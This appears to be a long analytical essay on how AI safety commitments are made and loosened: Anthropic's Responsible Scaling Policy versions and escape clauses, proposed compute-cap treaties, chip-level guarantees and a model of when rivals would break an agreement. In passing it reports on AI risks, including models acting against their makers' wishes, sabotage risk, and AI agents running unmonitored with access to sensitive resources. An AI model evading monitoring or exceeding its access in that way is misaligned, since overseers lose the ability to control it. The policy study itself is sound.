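In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, whereas Bulgaria had replaced its peg with a promise that was harder to break. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models whenever it could not make them safe enough. It now promises to stop only in certain circumstances, and publishes safety goals and regular reports on how dangerous its models are.

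### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) called its promise a Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making AI systems more capable. The policy dealt with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company worried that people might use a model to make weapons, and that a model might one day act on its own against its makers' wishes.

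Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A program that only played chess was at level 1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

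Each level came with required safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and theft would be expensive even for a state. The company could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic wrote that it was therefore committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

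The trigger for this if-then commitment was a set of tests that a model had to set off before it became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, a model would trigger the tests at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but the next test would come at 396, still well short of 600.

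If the tests gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume once the safeguards were in place or, if it found that the tests had been too cautious, once it had written new tests and amended the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, much as a central bank holds reserves to defend a peg.

Changing the policy was fairly easy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. Argentina had needed an act of Congress to leave its peg. If Anthropic dropped its promise, it would mainly lose trust.

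### How the escape clause widened

The first version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI could help stop it. The company would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. The clause resembled the wartime suspension of gold payments, because outsiders could probably recognise such an emergency and would be unlikely to suspect Anthropic of causing it. The clause did not cover ordinary competition, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

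In October 2024 a new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), extended the clause to cover competitors' actions, also in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to work hard to persuade the US government to act. It no longer promised to consult governments first.

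This made the clause much easier to invoke. Reckless competitors may be common in the AI industry rather than a rare emergency, and in the model from the first section, a government that uses its escape clause every year gets the same result as one that never made a promise. Anthropic would also have to judge whether a competitor's safeguards were equivalent to its own, although it could seldom observe them. Neither version specified when Anthropic would restore safeguards it had lowered, whereas a contingent rule includes the expectation that the original commitment will resume.

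METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped to invent such policies, had already recommended a competitor clause in 2023. In METR's version, a company had to try every other way of reducing the danger before invoking the clause. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe.

Other developers wrote similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if it could confirm that a competitor had released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such minimum. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February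 2025 said that whether the company adopted the framework's measures at all might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model would be of little use to someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon. Without a strong case, its 2024 policy required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards.

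The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have built such strong protection without the policy. Many teams had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to Claude had to run the classifiers too. A public goal backed by the leadership got busy people to prioritize the work.

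Karnofsky later led the rewriting of the policy, which makes his praise for the old version somewhat more credible. But he is unsure whether blocking these particular uses deserved so much effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention to a few prominent computer security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and away from many small improvements.

The policy also influenced other companies. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so. They add that such frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

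Anthropic also relaxed some requirements as the safeguards came due. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each new level before developing models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. On 14 May it stopped requiring itself to guard against theft by any sophisticated insider, where it had previously excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the model's restrictions, and very little from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. This may be right, but the company was both setting the standard and deciding whether it had met it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

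### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations to the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

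The company still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. In that case, Anthropic must match their safety before going ahead.

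| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | The same threshold passed by a competitor without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It is clearly ahead, or all close competitors are demonstrably safe | Loss of the lead, or too little evidence about competitors |

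Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The old policy also required Anthropic to add safeguards if it could not tell whether a model was dangerous. Under the new one, it has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

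Anthropic replaced the general pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain this in the report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must then approve the report. The required explanation partly preserves METR's original idea that a company using a competitor clause should have to admit it openly.

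Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general pause. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought best. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance were previously to see them. The others get a minimally redacted version.

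The company also redefined "highly capable" twice in those months. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the overall rate of progress. For example, if computing power and better methods normally make models nine times more powerful in a year, by a combined measure, doubling the rate would make them about 81 times more powerful (9 × 9). Even a large speedup from AI might not count, because the overall rate could stay the same if other sources of progress ran out. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration and has found this hard to define. But the definition also determines when the remaining duty to delay applies, and the company can change it as its models get closer to meeting it.

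### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing while others continue. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky goes further and thinks some competitors would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would stop if it could trust the others to.

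In 2023 Anthropic hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and competitors into acting too. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look alarmist and have less influence later.

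The next safeguards also looked unattainable. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds, and the company's leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within about two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirement in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

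### When declaring the threshold is expensive

Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop. That would have hurt the company enormously and, in his view, done the public little good. He does not think the company actually made unreasonable judgements.

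A small calculation shows how this pressure can affect even an honest assessor. Suppose the company thinks there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Overlooking a real crossing does harm H, while declaring one costs D whether or not it is real. The company should declare when

pH > D, which is to say when p > D/H

If the harm H is 100 and declaring only means adding safeguards that cost 5, the company should declare once the probability p exceeds 5 per cent. If declaring means a pause that costs 60, it waits until p exceeds 60 per cent. If it also counts only half of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, H is effectively 50 and the company will never declare, since p would have to exceed 120 per cent.

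Governments with pegs had reason to declare emergencies too readily, because doing so freed them from a duty. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, to wait for very strong evidence before declaring a threshold crossed, because the declaration would have brought a duty into force.

This was becoming a practical problem by the time Anthropic changed its policy. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The obligation therefore depended on a judgement that the company no longer felt able to make with confidence. Two weeks later,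 version 3.0 of the policy abolished both the threshold and the obligation. In the meantime Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, so it was not trying to avoid the subject. That report followed a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was written as practice for such obligations.

A company can reduce this pressure by making the declaration less harmful to itself, or by giving the decision to someone who would not be harmed by it. Anthropic mostly did the first, and Karnofsky expects its reports to be more honest as a result. The pressure remains in the two situations where Anthropic still has to delay. In those situations, it has a reason to conclude that its model is not highly capable, that competitors are close behind, or that competitors' safety is hard to judge.

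### Revising early or invoking the clause late

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used the competitor clause when it had to, but Karnofsky preferred to change the policy early. He thought the requirements were already distorting the company's work, since staff could either attempt the nearly impossible or make small improvements and hope that the thresholds were far off. He also thought that publishing an achievable plan while keeping the old requirements would have left employees unsure which to follow. He compares the new goals to aiming for a personal record in running, which makes most people run faster than aiming for a world record would.

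He also doubted that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone. He thought other companies would more likely have learned that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He believed that revising the promise in advance, with reasons, would send a better message than revising it under pressure, and that the last possible moment to do so might come soon.

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and openly explained why, which they think was the best option.

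Anthropic revised its policy early, much as the IMF's evaluators wished Argentina had left its peg in 1996 or 1997, when it could have done so calmly. A company revising its policy also doesn't risk setting off a run. But the early revision removed a possible warning. The 2024 clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger while it was actually lowering its safeguards, and that might have attracted more attention than a passage in a long report. Karnofsky's view that the warning would have had little effect is a guess, though a reasonable one given how slowly governments had acted until then.

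### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics cared more about what Anthropic had led people to believe than about whether a pause was a good idea. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to it. Others say people relied on the promise to pause when deciding where to work. These critics think a promise was never a commitment if the company can rewrite it when it dislikes the consequences.

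Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. But he says he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies and expected the first attempt to change a great deal. He has asked for details of who promised what to whom, and thinks he has seen few. Both sides can cite the 2023 text, which contains a plain commitment to pause and a warning that the company would amend the document as it learned more. But most of the amendments described there were new levels and better tests, and the company reserved a "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency.

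Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding, and that it has lost some people's trust as a result. They also argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal while the promise stood, but will now cause much less reaction if the company publishes a report admitting the high risk and justifying the release. They fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without being as transparent. They argue that Anthropic should press harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. Still, they came to see the change more favourably as they studied it. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they value honesty about that.

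The change closely fits the theory of time inconsistency. Anthropic gave up little by making the promise in 2023, when the dangerous abilities seemed some way off, and dropped it when it expected to reach them soon. Outsiders now have reason to doubt the remaining promises to delay, which would also become hard to keep just when they applied. Some critics add that Anthropic's leaders have a lot of money at stake in the company's growth. But a promise does little good if nobody expects the company to keep it. Like the countries that devalued in the 1920s to a parity they could defend, Anthropic may gain some credibility if it keeps its more modest promises for several years.

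Critics also objected that Anthropic said too little about the political implications of the change. Karnofsky thinks the change shows regulators that they cannot leave safety to the companies. One critic replied that this point was far too important to mention only once, in the middle of a long post. Another wanted the company's leaders to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, since political will depends partly on what developers say. A defender answered that Anthropic already does much of this in the new policy, where it sets out what the whole industry would have to do and invites outside review.

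### Do the published reports constrain Anthropic?

Version 3.0 relies heavily on public disclosure. Karnofsky noticed that after Anthropic described its safeguards in a public report in May 2025, employees who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next report. He hopes Risk Reports will have the same effect on a larger scale, and that other companies will feel pressure to match them. But Anthropic decides what to include and redact, so it could still write a vaguer report if it disliked what it would have to publish.

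Anthropic has so far published some unwelcome news. In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, it also kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses one episode in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Few companies would volunteer this, but the higher estimate did not by itself require Anthropic to do anything.

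Outside reviewers also check Anthropic's claims and can challenge its reasoning, but they cannot delay a model. In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published an independent review by METR alongside it. METR (2026) later reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, then updated that review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

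In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

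Version 3.4 requires an outside review of a report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Laws in California and the European Union now require some similar disclosures, which Anthropic cannot drop by rewriting its own policy. In the policy, Anthropic says it expects early arguments that models will not commit sabotage to rely heavily on the models' limited abilities. Those arguments will become less reassuring as the models improve. If the risk became high, Anthropic would have to describe it in its reports, but it could decide to continue except in the two situations in which it promised to delay.

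## Exit terms in proposed AI treaties and in rules locked into chips

Anthropic could loosen its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. Governments could bind AI developers and one another more tightly by signing a treaty that no member can rewrite alone, or by building rules into AI chips so that developers could not break the rules at will. Both ideas are still mostly proposals, but their designers have had to work out who may leave, for what reasons and how quickly. Some of their answers come from research on trade agreements and arms control.

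### Why trade agreements let governments break the rules

Most trade agreements let a government suspend part of what it promised when imports threaten one of its industries. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want such an escape clause and why using it must carry a penalty. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each year firms press their government to raise tariffs, and nobody can predict how hard. A government can keep the agreement, raise tariffs and accept a penalty fixed in advance, or raise tariffs and refuse the penalty, in which case the other country never cooperates again.

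Suppose future cooperation is worth 40 to a government. Raising tariffs would gain it 5 in most years but 60 in a rare bad year. Without an escape clause, it keeps tariffs low until the first bad year and then leaves for good, because 60 is more than 40. If a clause lets it raise tariffs for a penalty of 20, it keeps them low in ordinary years, and in the bad year it raises them, pays the penalty and stays in the agreement. If the penalty is only 3, it raises tariffs every year. If the penalty is 50, which is more than cooperation is worth, it leaves in the bad year as it would without the clause.

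In Flood and Isard's model of a peg, a very high penalty for exit keeps the government on the peg through almost any shock. A penalty that high would destroy an agreement with an escape clause, because a government that finds the penalty too high can still leave the agreement. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, since a government that wants to stay will accept it voluntarily. The international body only has to tell the other members whether it did. Under world trade rules, the penalty is often a cut in some other tariff, which makes up for part of the trading partner's loss.

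The record of trade disputes fits the theory loosely. Between 1975 and 1990, American industries brought 92 cases under the main US escape clause and won protection in 13. Governments can also tax imports that foreigners sell at unfairly low prices, without having to compensate anyone. They used this easier route more than 2,000 times worldwide between 1970 and 2001. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only the United States, and Rosendorff and Milner leave a proper test to others.

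They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. If a deal will last for decades, each side bargains hard over the initial terms because it will have to live with them. Those terms matter less if a clause lets governments adjust them later.

This kind of clause suits tariffs better than AI. A government that raises a tariff for three years can lower it again, and the damage is limited. If it allows one forbidden training run, the resulting model may be dangerous for as long as anyone has a copy. Other states would have much less reason to tolerate a temporary breach, even if the offender compensated them.

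Arms-control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause instead, which lets a member leave altogether after giving notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such a clause can attract members. States know they can get out if other members leave or circumstances change. A long notice period also protects the states that stay, because nobody can leave overnight to take advantage of them. The second reason draws on Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). In her work on how long agreements last, Barbara Koremenos also argues that states facing a lot of uncertainty tend to prefer agreements that expire and need renegotiating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

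### How states have left treaties

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the exit terms of earlier treaties before proposing terms for an AI treaty. None of those treaties set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with members who wanted to leave early.

| Treaty | Length | Terms for leaving | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
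| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months' notice, extraordinary events | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, extraordinary events | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months' notice, extraordinary events | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
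| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Either country could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The United States left in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force.

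North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the international nuclear inspectors. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice and so could leave almost immediately. Many governments rejected this claim, and Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

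Under the gold standard, the public accepted a suspension most readily when anyone could recognise the emergency and the government had not caused it. The treaties were less strict, because a departing state had to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision but judged for itself whether they were extraordinary enough. The United States cited a threat that other countries could dispute, and North Korea cited, in part, the inspectors' response to its own conduct. Neither treaty created an expectation that a departing state would return.

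Notice periods seem to have constrained withdrawal more than requirements to give reasons. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The new president rejoined after the country had been outside for only 107 days. The long delay depended on timing, because the agreement's three-year lock on withdrawal was still in force in 2017. The lock had long expired when the United States gave notice again in 2025, and the country was out within a year.

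### A limit on computing power that ends after five years

Finke imagines a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. He assumes the members cannot switch off one another's chips, so a state that cheats mainly risks its reputation. He also assumes some countries stay outside the treaty and are much less able to build advanced AI than its members.

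Such a cap would not stop AI from improving, because developers would keep finding better methods and data. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what once needed 243 times as much computing power. The cap would have less effect even though the number in the treaty stayed the same, much as a currency can become overvalued while its peg is unchanged.

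Finke's treaty would run for five years. During that time, a new international body would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then need to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

He leaves the conditions until later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. They should track the real danger, and everyone should be able to tell when a state has met them, but these aims conflict. A calendar date is easy to check but has little to do with safety. The absence of serious accidents is only weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap in place could deliberately cause an accident.

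Technical tests can also be unreliable triggers. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its trigger, its members might have raised the cap just before learning that the safeguards could be bypassed.

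The model for postponing the decision is the 1985 ozone treaty, whose members promised mainly to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The restriction would start at once, and the members would decide later on the conditions for loosening it.

The plan may be weakest if the members still disagree after five years. The cap then ends unless they agree to extend it, so a state that wants to train larger models only has to reject every proposal. That state has five years to prepare, and Finke warns that companies expecting the cap to end would also use the time to get ready for a burst of development. A known end date also gives members less reason to protect their reputations by complying, as in Barro and Gordon's argument. Finke suggests letting a subset of members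 approve the conditions if unanimity looks too unlikely.

### Where the four months come from

Finke would let a member leave before the five years are up if it cites extraordinary events and gives four months' notice. He bases the notice period on one scenario, in which a country outside the treaty, until then far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but one company had completed a frontier data centre in about four, so he chose four months.

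Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. A member that gives notice on 1 January is free of the cap on 1 May. A member that discovers the site and gives notice only on 1 March is free on 1 July, two months after the outsider's data centre is ready. The outsider would still need time to train its model, which gives the members some extra time. With two years' notice, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, even a member that gave notice on 1 January would be bound for 20 months after the data centre opened.

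Four months is fairly short for a treaty and would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke admits that the period might need to change if construction gets faster, or if the members find a reliable way to track or block other countries' chip purchases.

A government cannot give notice of a devaluation because traders would sell the currency at once. Treaty members can use notice of a withdrawal to prepare, or to persuade the departing state to stay. But notice under an AI treaty could set off something like a run. If the United States gave notice, China would have little reason to wait before giving its own, and vice versa. The treaty might then effectively end on the first day of the notice period, whatever happened to the outsider.

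Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. He points to the disputes over the Non-Proliferation and ABM treaties, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which had no clause for extraordinary events. The naval treaty is a mixed precedent. It slowed warship construction, but several members broke its spirit or its terms, and it ended on the earliest date it allowed.

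Without an exit clause, a member could still try to leave under the general law of treaties. That law allows withdrawal if all the parties consent, if they evidently meant to allow it, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way they did not foresee. Finke thinks the sudden rise of an outside competitor might count as such a change. But if the drafters had considered that possibility and decided against an exit clause, the other members could argue that the parties had foreseen it.

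He also thinks that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and that cheating would be easy under a treaty without technical enforcement. This seems a good reason to keep some lawful exit even if every capable country has signed. A government might want to leave because it discovered that another member was cheating, or a new government might disagree with the treaty. States that leave openly at least tell the others that they are no longer bound.

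Reputation may also fail to prevent cheating if AI makes a country much more powerful. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Making a promise publicly normally makes it more credible, because breaking it would anger voters and allies. But if AI gave the United States overwhelming power, it might no longer care much what other countries thought, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. In the peg model, the temptation to cheat could grow far beyond an exit cost that looked large when the government made the promise.

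### Commitments that a chip's owner cannot cancel

One response is to make certain actions physically difficult. Three reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency propose doing this with "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes the basic design. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

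The second processor could count how much computation had gone into a model and report the total with the results. A developer could then prove that it had stayed below a limit without revealing how it trained the model. This kind of verification leaves the developer free to break the limit and face the consequences. The processor could also enforce the limit by stopping the computation.

Chip owners could use the enforcement to bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which the owner of a set of chips accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it early. Other people can check that the rule is in place. Two rival states could each accept the same rule without submitting to an international authority. If neither wants to go first, they can take turns binding a small share of their chips, so that neither ever risks much by trusting the other.

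Both sides would also promise to renew early. For example, if each commitment lasts 12 months and each state promises to renew after nine, a state that fails to renew on time gives its rival three months' warning while both are still bound. Unlike an ordinary notice clause, this doesn't depend on the departing state announcing its exit.

A larger group of states could instead have the manufacturer install one set of rules in every chip. No member could then abandon the rules by political decision alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave slowly, and perhaps visibly, by producing new ones without the guarantee processor. States that depend on foreign chips could not leave this way.

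### Who may change the rules

Rules this hard to remove need a way to be changed, because nobody can list in advance every dangerous use of a chip. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), acknowledges that a complete rule would have to classify every possible computation as dangerous or safe. For example, a chip cannot detect whether its owner is searching a computer system for flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

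In the basic scheme, a chip accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs has cryptographically signed them. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chip then stops working unless its owner has installed newer ones. This prevents owners from keeping old rules that suit them better.

Because the rules expire, one approver could stop every chip in the system within three months by refusing to sign anything, and could use that threat to demand concessions from the other states. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. They considered letting any single approver do so, but a state could then sign stricter rules with the others and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. A majority requirement makes this harder. With three approvers, two could still refuse an extension and make demands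 of the third.

They also discuss a baseline that a chip would fall back on when its other rules expired. It would permanently allow computing on small clusters of chips and the use of models that authorities had already approved as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights because no later government could take these uses away. But if an approved model proved dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw the permission, and engineers might be unable to fix mistakes in the baseline.

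Most of these choices concern what happens when states cannot agree:

| Arrangement | Result of a deadlock | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year treaty | The cap ends unless members extend it | States that want to train larger models |
| Chip rules without extension | The chips stop working | A state that can do without these chips for longer |
| Chip rules that a majority can extend | The old rules continue | States satisfied with the old rules |
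| Chip rules with a baseline | Only small or approved computing continues | States that want tighter limits |

Requiring every approver's signature protects each state from rules aimed at its own industry. It also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the system can become, as Aarne and Petrie point out. A similar rule in the European exchange-rate mechanism let Germany's partners block a change of parities for years. If researchers discovered a new danger in AI training, one approver could likewise keep the old rules in force, as long as enough of the others preferred those rules to a shutdown.

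One alternative is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would not have to fear unreasonable new demands, but a ratchet would make sense only if the first rules were very strict. Aarne and Petrie can imagine governments accepting such rules after a major accident, when everyone agreed that the danger was real but nobody knew how large it was.

### When breaking the agreement would pay

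Aarne and Petrie use a small model to ask whether two rival states would keep such an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1 for each state. If one state breaks it, the other responds as soon as it finds out, and both race to build more powerful AI. Winning the race is worth W. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

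W × (1 − d) × q < 1

Their main example sets W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent. The agreement then holds if q is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. They sometimes round this to 75 per cent, but at exactly 75 per cent cheating would be worth 1.01, slightly above the break-even value of 1.

They took the 10 per cent from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they assumed that a race without any agreement would be more dangerous. The value of winning is closer to a guess. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. The choice matters a great deal, as the highest safe value of q shows:

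| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, even an equal race (q at 50 per cent) is worth more to a state than the agreement. No verification system could then sustain the agreement, because the state would want to race even without a head start.

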